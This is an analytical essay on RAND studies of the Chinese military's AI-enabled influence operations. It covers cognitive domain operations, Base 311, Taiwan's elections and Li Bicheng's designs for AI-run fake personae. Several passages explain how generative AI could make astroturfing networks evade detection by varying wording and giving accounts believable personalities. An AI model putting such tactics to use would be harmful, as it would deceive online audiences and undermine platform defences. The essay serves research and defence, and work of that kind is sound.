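# How RAND analysts assess the Chinese military's AI-enabled influence operations

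## What the analysts study and the Chinese military terms they use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party. Since the early 2000s its officers and researchers have written at length about how to shape what foreign leaders, soldiers and citizens believe, and in the past decade much of that writing has dealt with social media and artificial intelligence. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes, decides or does, and it is cyber-enabled if it runs over the internet. PLA authors have high hopes for such operations. Since 2019 a small group of analysts, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organisation, has studied how far those hopes match what the PLA can do and what its operations achieve.

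Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga has written or co-written most of this work. TIME's author page, *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Bill Marcellino*, described him in 2024 as a RAND policy researcher who studies Chinese strategies for social media manipulation, and William Marcellino as a senior behavioural scientist there who works on AI and disinformation. In *The Rise of Generative AI* (2023), Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues examined what generative AI could add to Chinese astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to make a view look widely supported. Michael Chase, who co-wrote the early study "Borrowing a Boat Out to Sea" (2019), was a senior political scientist at RAND until he left to become the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China in February 2021. The U.S. Department of War's *Michael S. Chase* page now lists him as a former official in that post.

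The PLA is one part of what the analysts call the Party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. Several other parts probably run online influence operations too. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) named the Party's Propaganda Department, the foreign ministry and the Ministry of State Security among the likely ones. He assumed that the PLA performs well compared with them, partly because of its technical skill and partly because outsiders rarely trace an operation to it. The second reason is weak, since outsiders would also rarely trace operations to a force that ran few of them.

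### From the Three Warfares to cognitive domain operations

In the early and mid-2000s, the PLA grouped its ideas about persuasion under the term Three Warfares. Beauchamp-Mustafaga explains in *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023) that psychological warfare targets enemy decision-makers and troops. Public opinion warfare targets the wider enemy population and international audiences. Legal warfare uses legal argument to justify Chinese actions and discredit the enemy's. Online operations generally belonged to public opinion warfare, although some PLA authors still write "psychological warfare" when they mean one of the other two.

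The purposes of psychological warfare have changed little since then. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists five: to degrade the adversary's decisions, weaken its will to fight, undermine public support for the war, undermine the government from within, and support deterrence. He also cites a five-step account of how an operation works, from a 2016 book by the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The attacker collects information on the target, produces content and delivers it. The target takes in the content, and the attacker then looks for signs of its effect and adjusts. New technology can help fairly directly with the first three steps, but because the fourth happens in the target's mind, success at those three is weak evidence that the operation will have its intended effect.

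Since the late 2010s, the newer term "cognitive domain operations" has replaced older terms for much of this activity. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019), an article in the journal *China Brief*, introduced the concept as the next stage of psychological warfare. It covers the use of information to influence how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to command decisions in war. The aim is "mind superiority", which PLA theorists add to the older goals of superiority at sea, in the air and in information. The PLA used to think of war in terms of land, sea and air, and later space and cyber. These theorists instead divide conflict into a physical domain, an information domain and a cognitive domain, which consists of perception, belief and judgment.

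Zeng Huafeng of the National University of Defense Technology, a leading theorist of the cognitive domain, proposed four tactics for winning in it: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting a population off from its historical memory so that it becomes open to new values, changing the ideology of elites, and taking apart the symbols on which a national identity rests. The concept was much narrower at first. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA writing from 2005, which borrowed the concept from a 2001 US Defense Department report, dealt mainly with how commanders make decisions in wartime and gave the internet a minor role.

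Between about 2013 and 2016, PLA authors worried that the United States was using the internet to undermine Communist Party rule, and they saw the 2009 Iranian protests and the Arab Spring as warnings. This fear widened PLA thinking about targets, and from 2016 its journals began to discuss targeting foreign populations in peacetime. *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga 2023) likewise concludes that the PLA's interest in social media was defensive at first. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's emphasis has shifted slightly. In 2019 he described cognitive domain operations as largely inspired by the US military. In the 2024 testimony he wrote that PLA researchers often credit the Americans, but that the real driver is the security of the Party's rule, the PLA's first priority. The two accounts are compatible if the PLA borrowed its terms from the United States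 but was motivated by domestic concerns.

The testimony also ties cognitive domain operations to "intelligentization", the PLA's word for building AI into warfare. On this reading, they update the Three Warfares for a period in which the PLA's planners expect AI to drive military change. The Three Warfares date from an earlier period, when the planners had computers and networks in mind.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga sets out four aspects of the concept. "Reading the brain" means working out how other people think. "Controlling the brain" means influencing an adversary's thoughts and behaviour, or even directing them. "Resembling the brain" means using the human brain as a model for better computers, and "strengthening the brain" means improving the thinking and performance of one's own side. Social media campaigns draw mainly on reading and controlling, but controlling the brain can also involve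 hardware. His practical example is PLA interest in non-lethal directed-energy weapons, like the US military's Active Denial System, which drives people off with a beam that heats the skin. An article about cognitive domain operations may therefore have nothing to do with fake accounts, so a rising number of such articles is poor evidence of growing interest in fake accounts.

Some PLA researchers go further and argue that the cognitive domain is now the main focus of war. They start from the PLA's theory that modern wars are contests between systems of forces, sensors and command networks. A side can win such a contest by disabling the enemy's system, well before destroying its army. The enemy can still fight at that point, so the war ends only when its leaders decide to accept defeat. These researchers therefore see surrender as a psychological event, and believe that whoever can bring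 it about can win with little physical destruction. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2023 report contains a related argument that as machines take over more of the fighting, the decisions left to humans matter more.

This has some merit as an account of how wars end. It identifies the decision that matters but leaves open whether online messages can influence it. Leaders under attack weigh their losses, their allies and their own survival, and messages compete with all of these.

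Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in 2024 that treating cognition as the new focus of warfare was "not yet the official PLA view". The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains, but not cognition. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms dates from 2011, before the cognitive terms became popular, and defines none of them, although Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects later editions to do so. He still judges cognitive domain operations to be the most prominent concept behind the PLA's current online influence work.

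### Base 311 and the 2024 reorganisation

The PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations is Base 311, also designated Unit 61716, which has historically focused on Taiwan. According to The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, the base has six regiments and houses the China Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, a PLA-run broadcaster founded in 1991 whose output includes the Voice of the Taiwan Strait. Its work began with radio and television and has since spread to the internet.

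The analysts' studies describe Base 311 as part of the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA created in late 2015 to bring together its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. The force's Network Systems Department oversaw the base. On 19 April 2024, less than three months after the testimony, Beijing disbanded the Strategic Support Force and replaced it with three new forces, according to CNA's *PLA UPDATE* (2024). The Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* reports that the Network Systems Department became the Cyberspace Force and now answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the top body in China's armed forces. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, also traces the Cyberspace Force to that department.

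The fate of Base 311 is less clear. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) reconstructs the new organisation from recruitment notices, procurement documents and academic papers. He places psychological warfare in the Cyberspace Operations Base, a command headquartered in Beijing that is also responsible for cyber attack and electronic warfare. He identifies many of its cyber, electronic warfare and research units by number but does not mention Base 311. The base most likely moved to the Cyberspace Force, perhaps under a new designation, because its parent department became that force, but it is unknown whether the base survives as a separate unit.

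### Reading inputs instead of outputs

Beauchamp-Mustafaga starts with the inputs to influence operations: the strategy, research and planning that come before them. Much other research starts with outputs, the posts and accounts that platforms or investigators find. He describes working back from outputs as "inherently an incomplete and retrospective reverse engineering" of Chinese intent and capabilities. Attribution adds to the difficulty because investigators may be confident that a network of accounts serves Beijing and still be unable to tell whether the PLA or a ministry runs it.

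Beauchamp-Mustafaga's example of what inputs can offer is an October 2018 article by computer engineers at Base 311 about the equipment needed for cognitive domain operations. They named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan. They also admitted that the PLA had done "little research" on technology for operating on mainstream social networks, and called for better data analysis, language processing and deep learning. Taiwan held local elections the following month, and its government accused China of interfering in them through social media, among other channels. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article probably reflected the PLA's preparations. The unit, the platforms and the date all fit, and studying suspicious accounts could not have revealed as much about what the unit believed it lacked. But the article does not record an operation, and parts of it read like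 a request for equipment, so the engineers may have emphasized gaps to get funding.

Because sources vary widely in authority, Beauchamp-Mustafaga grades them by the author's affiliation and expertise, the place of publication and any government funding. For instance, he set aside a 2020 article on AI and psychological warfare because its author taught at Beijing Forestry University, had no earlier work on the subject and acknowledged no government grant. He regards none of the remaining sources as "singularly authoritative" and draws his conclusions from them taken together.

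PLA textbooks and dictionaries are the most authoritative sources. They show what the PLA teaches its officers and where its authors agree, but they change slowly and contain little operational detail. Journal and newspaper articles are more current but much harder to interpret, because some may reflect policy, especially when the author serves in a relevant unit or holds a military grant, while in others a researcher is arguing for his or her own view. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concedes in the 2023 report that he could not determine whether the most ambitious writers on psychological warfare represent mainstream PLA thought or are "outliers competing for resources".

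A large share of the articles describe what their authors believe the United States is doing, not always reliably. One PLA article that Beauchamp-Mustafaga consulted in 2019 claimed that a US Army manual focused on the cognitive domain, which it does not, apparently because the article relied on other PLA writing. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga found PLA researchers citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the earliest case of "social media warfare", although social media did not yet exist. Beauchamp-Mustafaga argues that this preoccupation with American threats does not mean the PLA has no offensive intentions of its own. His argument is fair, since an officer can study a method in order to copy it, but an article about an American programme cannot by itself establish that a Chinese one exists.

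Counting articles can mean counting the same opinion twice. In the 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes two cases in which PLA-linked authors published much the same text twice within months under different titles.

Patents and purchasing records give more direct evidence of what the PLA is doing. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reported in 2019 that the PLA had been patenting technologies related to the cognitive domain since at least 2018. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied PLA requests for proposals in *China's Military AI Wish List*. It found requests for tools to generate and detect deepfakes, and took them as a sign of work on AI-enabled psychological warfare. A request shows that an office wants a tool and may have money for it, but not that a supplier delivered one that works or that anybody used it against a foreign audience. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2023 report also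 does not verify that the technologies it discusses would work in the real world.

He answers part of this objection by arguing that if China's leaders came to believe they could predict or steer an adversary's decisions, they might take risks in a crisis, whether or not the technology worked. The writings are good evidence of that danger because they record what people inside the PLA think is possible. To judge an operation's effect on its audience, the analysts have to go back to outputs, because the writings provide no evidence of it.

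Secrecy is the method's main limitation. A classified programme may leave no article, patent or public tender, so a lack of published evidence could mean either that the PLA is inactive or that it is hiding its work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga tries to compensate by checking different kinds of Chinese sources against one another and against foreign government publications and press reports. This helps with programmes that have left some trace, but it cannot show how many have left none.

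## Studies before generative AI, 2019 to mid-2023

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Chase published "Borrowing a Boat Out to Sea" in 2019 through the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University, when few researchers had looked at how the Chinese military uses social media. The title comes from a phrase used in Chinese propaganda work, which CNA, a US research organisation, explains as using foreign media outlets to carry Chinese-produced content to audiences abroad. The state news agency Xinhua pairs the phrase with "shipbuilding to go out to sea", which means building up China's own capacity, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2023). On social media, the borrowed boats are platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, which already have the audience and which the PLA does not have to build or run.

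Foreign platforms can shut down influence operations that use them. On 19 August 2019 Twitter released data on a network of accounts it had linked to an operation against the Hong Kong protests, and after a tip from Twitter, Facebook dismantled a smaller network. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) analysed the data within weeks and judged in *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019) that the operation looked small and hastily assembled. The platforms linked the accounts to the Chinese government, but nobody publicly established which part of it ran them, so the episode is poor evidence of what the PLA itself could do.

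*Chinese Disinformation Efforts on Social Media* (Harold, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Hornung, 2021) takes from the 2019 study three strategies that PLA propagandists recommend for open messaging. The first is to respond to a sudden event before public opinion hardens. PLA writers have discussed the Scarborough Shoal dispute and the US indictment of Chinese officers for hacking as events of this kind. The second, for quieter periods, is to set the agenda by keeping the audience's attention on subjects that favour the PLA. The third is to revise a message that fails to persuade and try again. These are ordinary public relations practices. Social media makes them faster and shows which posts people engage with, although engagement is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind.

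Most of the publicly available PLA writing about social media comes from propaganda specialists and deals with open messaging. Fewer authors discuss covert or hostile methods. Some propose "public opinion decapitation", which means demonising an enemy leader to weaken the authority of his orders. They drew the idea from American operations against Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. Others recommend spreading rumours and exaggerating conflicts of interest in the enemy camp.

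### From threat to tool

The PLA's early, defensive interest in social media probably had domestic causes too. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga note that China faced protests in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009, while this thinking took shape. A few officers saw offensive uses early. In May 2011, two authors in a defence journal suggested using data from Facebook and Twitter to target messages at particular people, and using opinion leaders to steer public discussion. But Harold and colleagues found that PLA authors began paying much more attention to the subject only around 2014, with another increase from 2016.

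They suggest the delay occurred because the PLA was busy with defence at home and because it had no pressing need for an offensive tool while Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president from 2008 to 2016, was improving relations with Beijing. The second reason fits the rise in 2016, when Ma left office, better than the rise in 2014. The 2014 rise must have had another cause, and writings from Base 311 suggest it was events in Taiwan.

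The number of PLA articles mentioning social media grew until 2017 and then levelled off or fell slightly. Harold and colleagues suggest that the PLA may have caught up with the subject and turned to operations. They also acknowledge that their search terms or databases may have missed some articles, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

Harold and colleagues found no official PLA doctrine for social media. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, does not mention social media, and neither do the defence white papers of 2013, 2015 and 2019. Among the core texts, only the National Defense University's 2015 *Science of Military Strategy* does. PLA authors took most of their specific ideas from what the United States, Russia and others had done in conflicts such as those in Libya, Syria and Ukraine, and Harold and colleagues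 saw "little if any innovation" compared with other militaries. They added that the PLA's real capability might become visible only in a crisis or a war.

### Taiwan's elections in 2018 and 2020

The analysts come closest to connecting PLA writing with an actual campaign in their work on Taiwan. *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun, 2021) traces Base 311's interest in social media over seven years, mostly through articles by staff of its broadcaster, Huayi. In 2011, a Huayi online editor recommended using microblogs for propaganda and enlisting opinion leaders to change the direction of debate. Three years later, Huayi staff still treated Facebook and Twitter largely as a support for radio.

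Their tone changed after Taiwan's 2014 Sunflower Movement, in which protesters opposed a trade agreement with China. One pair of authors called the internet the "fuse" of the protests and recommended that propagandists set up pages on Taiwanese social networks and build a following. Another group studied how Ko Wen-je had used social media and data analysis to win the Taipei mayoral election that November. They admired the technique but worried that the same tools were spreading support for independence. Base 311's staff thus went through the same change as the wider PLA, but they often discussed threat and opportunity in the same article.

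In 2016, after Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won Taiwan's presidency, a Huayi author called for "online public opinion intervention", in which mainland scholars would join Taiwanese online media, argue with users there and lead them towards views that suited Beijing. This was rather old-fashioned compared with the October 2018 article on equipment for cognitive domain operations, in which engineers proposed software to follow the mood of internet users and synthetic voices made with deep learning.

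The engineers also recommended secretly leasing existing platforms and buying mature "local" capabilities. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun could not tell what "local" meant. It may refer to propaganda organisations in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, or to Taiwanese media and contractors, who might not know whom they were working for. If it refers to Taiwanese media and contractors, the PLA would have been planning to recruit inside Taiwan, which is more serious than posting from across the strait.

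Just before the vote of November 2018, members of the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's intelligence agency, publicly named the Strategic Support Force, then the parent of Base 311, as the main organisation behind social media disinformation. They suggested that the force had about 300,000 personnel, but it had many other duties, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the disinformation operation. The bureau's director-general, Peng Sheng-chu, said publicly that Beijing and the PLA were trying to interfere in the elections with fake news aimed at Taiwanese media.

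The government published little to support this. President Tsai warned of fake news but was vague about its source, and after heavy election losses her party blamed its own shortcomings more than disinformation. A parliamentary committee's May 2019 report dealt mostly with countermeasures. Taiwan has released nothing like the declassified US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in 2016. The public case therefore consists of an accusation from an agency with access to secret information and a set of articles showing what Base 311 wanted to do. No published evidence connects the unit to particular accounts.

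Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun conclude that the PLA prepared for a covert campaign and "may have executed" one. The articles support the first claim well, and the hedge on the second is right. The two analysts are less careful when they suggest that the 2015 study of Ko's campaign was put into practice in 2018, when Facebook groups reportedly run from China supported Han Kuo-yu, the surprise winner of the Kaohsiung mayoral race. Supporting a candidate through Facebook groups is an obvious tactic, and whoever ran the groups could easily have thought of it without the study. It is also easy to find advice that matches events after they have happened. A fairer test would count the recommendations that nobody acted on.

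Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun found the government equally vague about Chinese planning for the January 2020 election, in which Tsai won a second term. They also warned against judging interference by who wins, because this assumes that one party benefited and turns the inquiry into a partisan quarrel. Neither Han's victory in 2018 nor Tsai's in 2020 shows whether Chinese manipulation worked. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know who saw the material and how those people would have voted without it.

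### What interviews in Asia added

Harold, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Hornung drew on meetings with people who had observed Chinese operations first-hand. The US Air Force Special Operations Command commissioned their study, and the team made three trips to Asia. In one week in Taiwan in early 2019, they met more than 75 officials, academics, civil society workers, US diplomats and others. They finished the draft in August 2019, two years before RAND published it, so their assessment of Taiwan covers the 2018 elections but not the 2020 ones.

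RAND analysts concluded that China was using Taiwan as a test bed for disinformation on social media, with "mixed and somewhat limited results". They saw mainly political effects and few on military operations. Much of the commentary on the 2018 elections suggested a larger impact, but the analysts' finding rests on expert opinion and documented incidents, not on measurements of what voters believed.

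Attribution was again the weak point. Harold and colleagues write that the Strategic Support Force conducted many of the campaigns. Their evidence includes the views of a Taiwanese academic, who told them that the 2015 military reforms had greatly accelerated China's use of disinformation, and a think-tank analyst, who called the force the main source of it. They acknowledge that much of what they learned was impressionistic and drawn from interpretations that were plausible and widespread in Taiwan. But a widespread interpretation may have few independent sources, because Taiwan's experts read the same newspapers and talk to one another. The National Security Bureau had also named the Strategic Support Force in the press only a few months earlier.

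The team found little evidence of similar operations in Singapore, the Philippines or Japan, even though China seemed to have motive and opportunity there. They suggest that Beijing may have had more effective ways of influencing those countries, or other priorities. Language is another possible explanation, since they call the PLA's ability to write convincing foreign-language content a "critical question". That would help explain Japan but not Singapore, where most people are ethnic Chinese and Mandarin is an official language, so at least some of the restraint was probably deliberate.

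The RAND team expected ethnic Chinese service members to be among China's first targets in the US military, reached through Chinese-language posts on WeChat, Weibo, Facebook and Twitter. The team also thought China might spread rumours in communities around American bases, because interviewees in Taiwan believed China had already done so around Taiwanese ones. Both forecasts rest on how Beijing has treated Chinese communities abroad and on the Taiwanese experience. The team had no confirmed case of China using either tactic against American forces.

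### Psychological warfare and misplaced confidence

*Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* covers more than social media. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote it for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic analysis. He finished the research in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and RAND published the report in June 2023. He surveyed what PLA researchers hoped to gain from advanced computing and brain science, along with older proposals that had persisted, such as sonic weapons, holograms and subliminal messages.

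He then asked which capabilities would serve the five objectives of Chinese psychological warfare. Manipulated content, including deepfakes, would mainly degrade enemy leaders' decisions, and could help somewhat with all the other objectives. Non-lethal weapons would mainly weaken enemy troops' will. Cognitive modelling, which combines large amounts of data with brain science to predict a leader's decisions, would mainly support deterrence.

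These capabilities were at very different stages. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found strong evidence that the PLA had already developed and used laser weapons and tools for manipulating information, though he could not tell whether it intended them for psychological warfare. Interest in cognitive modelling was growing, but PLA researchers listed accurate modelling and simulation among their difficulties, and it was unclear whether the PLA could obtain the data such models would need and make that data usable.

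They also complained about the quality of personnel and their foreign-language skills. Those writing about Taiwan had a related worry about culture. In 2014 Huayi staff told propagandists to study the new generation of Taiwanese and write in its style and vocabulary. A graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute warned in 2017 that on Taiwanese forums, where people mix Mandarin with Southern Min, one sentence in a northern mainland style would stand out and put up an "invisible wall". He recommended a "Taiwanese flavour" and explained how to achieve it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun take the article as a sign that the goal of manipulating Taiwanese social media had spread across the PLA. That is a lot to conclude from one student's article, especially as he came from the Fujian area, probably spoke Southern Min and may simply have chosen a subject he knew.

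His warning is better evidence of weakness. Taiwan ought to be the PLA's easiest foreign audience, since most people there read Chinese and Base 311 has specialised in Taiwan for decades. If Taiwanese readers could tell that the writers were from the mainland, those writers would probably have more trouble in English or Japanese. The analysts later saw generative AI as a possible remedy.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that most of the capabilities in his 2023 survey were unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour fundamentally or have major implications for the United States, even if China acquired them. He thought better manipulation of information would increase the threat only marginally, because the United States could take steps to limit it. His main worry was "misplaced overconfidence" among China's leaders.

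Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns that Beijing might respond unpredictably if it discovered, in the middle of a confrontation, that it had misjudged its opponent and that its means of controlling escalation did not work. For example, China's leaders might come to trust a model built to predict how an American president would respond to a blockade of Taiwan. If the model predicted that the right messages, sent to the right people, would persuade the president not to fight, or at least to keep the fighting limited, the leaders might order a blockade they would otherwise have thought too risky. If the president then did something the model had not predicted, they would learn of their mistake with the blockade already under way.

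The leaders would have ignored the model and lost little if they had known it was weak. If it had worked, they would at least have predicted their opponent's behavior correctly, though Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers that a serious problem for the United States too.

The likelihood of this scenario depends largely on whether such trust could develop. The PLA's published complaints that it lacks linguists and accurate models suggest that it is not overconfident. But these complaints come mostly from researchers and practitioners, and senior leaders may hear a more flattering account. Beauchamp-Mustafaga presented the scenario as a high-risk possibility without estimating how likely it was.

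The Taiwanese cases suggest one way false confidence could grow. If outside researchers cannot tell what the 2018 operations achieved, the people who ran them may not know either. They can count posts and followers, and they saw Han, a candidate friendlier to Beijing, win an election few had expected him to win. An officer whose budget depended on such a campaign would have a strong incentive to credit it with Han's victory.

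## Generative AI and the Li Bicheng studies, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could write fluently in whatever style a user asked for, which PLA propagandists had long struggled to do for foreign readers. Marcellino and colleagues drafted *The Rise of Generative AI* in February 2023, revised it lightly in May and published it in September. They use "generative AI" to mean models that produce text, images or other media, usually from a written prompt. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They thought Russia, Iran and non-state groups might also misuse these tools, and chose the PLA as their main example.

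### Three generations of social media manipulation

RAND analysts sort social media manipulation into three generations by the technology used to produce the content. Generation 1.0, which dates from at least 2010, relied on simple social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. People wrote most of the text. The bots posted it continuously and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to detect.

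In generation 2.0, early machine learning made the bots somewhat more lifelike. They could fill out their profiles with material from the internet, follow a roughly human schedule and give limited replies. Operators also had deepfakes, videos or recordings faked with AI, such as the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, seemed to tell his troops to surrender. Careful viewers could usually spot such videos because the lips didn't match the speech or the skin looked odd.

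Generation 3.0 uses generative AI to make tailored text and images in bulk. Language models can also plan a task, attempt it and revise the plan, so RAND's analysts thought a model might eventually run an entire operation, deciding when and where to post as well as what to write.

The boundary between generations 2.0 and 3.0 is loose. The RAND analysts acknowledge in a note that deepfakes are technically generative AI too, and they place China's reported use of AI-made profile pictures and synthetic presenters in generation 2.0. Generation 3.0 differs in quality, variety and scale, so a single AI-made image in a campaign is not enough to show that the campaign belongs to it.

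### The messenger and the message

Marcellino and colleagues see the main gain from generative AI in the "plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". They consider better-written falsehoods only a modest improvement, since people could already write good ones. The radical change, in their view, is a huge network of accounts that each look like a person. They describe an online acquaintance who shares your hobby, gets the jokes, posts pictures of the dog and a camping trip, and occasionally gives a political opinion. Thousands of these artificial acquaintances, all with the same political leaning, could make a minority view look like the prevailing one.

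Base 311 had already shown interest in this slow approach. In 2018, two authors from its broadcaster, Huayi, published an article that the RAND analysts think was probably meant as a guide to manipulating Facebook. It recommended taking part in ordinary conversation well before introducing politics. Keeping up even one such persona takes a human operator many hours, and generative AI could do most of that work.

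The RAND analysts expect generative AI to make fake accounts seem more authentic, because the accounts could answer other users individually and post their own pictures, although a long conversation might still expose them. They also expect it to save labour, since operators of older bots had to choose between convincing content and cheap content. Large networks would become cheaper to run as well. The analysts write that costs would not rise with scale once a network was set up. That overstates the point, because every post uses some computing power, but an extra account would cost far less than an extra employee.

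Finally, generative AI makes influence networks harder to detect. Investigators have often found Chinese and Russian networks because many accounts repeated the same text, but a model can word every post differently. Varied wording doesn't hide how someone opened the accounts or paid for advertisements. The RAND analysts therefore advise platforms to concentrate on fake accounts, which may become the limiting factor once content is easy to produce. They also say that obtaining fake accounts has never been very difficult. Both can be true only if platforms have so far made fake accounts too easy to obtain, in which case much of the threat depends on what the platforms do next.

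Generative AI would help some tactics less than others. The analysts were unsure how much it would help with memes and misleading infographics, which may still need human insight to work, and they thought the same might be true of exploiting a platform's ranking algorithm.

They also concede that believable content need not persuade anyone. They cite research in which social media campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions, and pro-Western campaigns, attributed to the US government, that had little influence. They counter that America's adversaries evidently think such operations work, but this is weak support because those adversaries have an incentive to overrate them. A better reply would be that astroturfing can work without changing strong opinions, because it aims to change what people believe everybody else thinks. Studies of firmly held views provide little evidence about that.

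In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but finds it still uncertain whether they move public opinion. In September 2024, a US intelligence official similarly told reporters that AI was an "accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" in that year's election (The Washington Times, 2024).

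Most of the technical limits described in RAND's 2023 paper no longer apply. At the time, image models drew hands with seven fingers, and attentive readers could often tell that something was wrong with a model's text. When drafting of the paper began, language models could take in two to four pages at a time. Within months they could take in eight, and one model could reportedly take in 40. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to develop, and by one estimate ChatGPT cost $100,000 a day to run. According to the paper, such costs might deter some non-state groups but not the PLA, whose budget it put at more than $290 billion.

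Operators no longer have to pay to build a model. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) describes campaigns in which AI agents, built on freely available Chinese models, handled every stage from opening accounts to coordinating messages. US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, and the report does not name the PLA. Marcellino and colleagues had told readers to prepare for end-to-end systems within "months rather than years", though they offered this timing as a planning scenario, not a firm forecast. Reports of such systems appeared about three years later.

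### Astroturfing in Taiwan

The authors apply their argument to Taiwan in a table of seven tactics, listing each tactic's past weakness and the change they expect. The weakness of astroturfing was that Beijing relied largely on comments written by people, which limited quality and scale. They predict that the tactic will "increase dramatically" because generative AI would let bots write comments that readers could hardly tell from human ones.

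A campaign might try to suggest that most Taiwanese oppose an arms purchase. A few dozen employees can't write enough original comments for this, so they reuse them, and a reader can identify the network by finding the same sentence under twenty names. Some employees may also mistakenly use the mainland's simplified characters instead of Taiwan's traditional ones. A language model could write in traditional characters and give each account its own wording, interests and apparent age.

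This would remove the signs that used to expose the network. The table compares only how propagandists make and spread their material, so it does not show whether the change would alter anyone's view of the arms purchase. The paper also acknowledges uncertainty about how far a shortage of labour had held Beijing back. If the main problem was that Taiwanese voters disliked the message, making it easier to produce would help much less.

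Beauchamp-Mustafaga told reporters in September 2023 that Taiwan's 2024 presidential election was "logically the next target". According to Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* (2023), the RAND researchers had no specific information that Taiwan would be a major target. The forecast was based on Beijing's earlier intentions and conduct, including its reported interference in past Taiwanese elections.

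The 2023 paper says to watch for Chinese language models built around Taiwanese text, such as text from the popular Taiwanese forum PTT. Later evidence is more modest. Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a Chinese content farm that left part of an AI prompt in a post, asking for a version in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Jao also describes a network that people still seemed to be running by hand before Meta removed it.

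### Li Bicheng's career and designs

Marcellino and colleagues looked for evidence that the PLA might want an automated system in the work of Li Bicheng, who had been designing one for years. Li had spent his career at PLA research institutions, and the 2024 RAND study of his work dates a mid-career move to 2016. He is now a professor at Huaqiao University and no longer claims a PLA affiliation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified in 2024 that Li still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding.

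Li's "Model for a System of Online Public Opinion Struggle and Countermeasures" appeared in the journal *National Defense Technology*. In it he called for the PLA to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", the Party's term for steering what people think. RAND's analysts date the article to October 2016. Li's page at Huaqiao University lists it under 2015, which would place it before his move. It also lists papers on image search and on telling apart people who share a name, so his interest in propaganda grew alongside more ordinary work on text and image processing.

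In June 2019, Li and two co-authors, Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao, wrote that automated accounts failed because their posts were mechanical and took no account of personality, occupation or age, which made them "easily identified and deleted". Four years later, RAND came to a similar conclusion, that the lack of a believable person behind the text mattered more than the text itself.

As a remedy, Li proposed a network of "intelligent agents", fake personae under AI control. Each agent would receive orders and a picture of current opinion from a command centre, write posts in character, adjust its timing and approach as the discussion developed, publish the posts, and coordinate with other agents. In 2020 Li and colleagues drew this as a single system in which trained models and official instructions together determine what the agents post and when.

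Generative AI clearly helps with writing in character. Marcellino and colleagues thought models able to act on their own might also help with timing, publication and coordination. People would still give the orders, so the design would automate propagandists' work but leave the choice of message to the Party. If that message is unpopular abroad, the agents would have the same difficulty promoting it as human propagandists do.

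Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US commission that Li "essentially foresaw the rise of generative AI". Li did foresee the need for it, but others developed the technology that suited his design. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Li published an article on adding emotion to machine-written text. It used a modified version of BERT, an older Google language model, and the RAND analysts classed it as generation 2.0. Journals publish slowly, so Li may have known more than the article shows.

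### The October 2024 study

RAND's fullest treatment of the case is *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a 183-page study by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, published on 1 October 2024. Yang (2024) reports in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* that the study draws on more than 220 Chinese-language journal articles and more than 20 English-language conference articles by Li. It examines one author's work in much more depth than any of the earlier studies.

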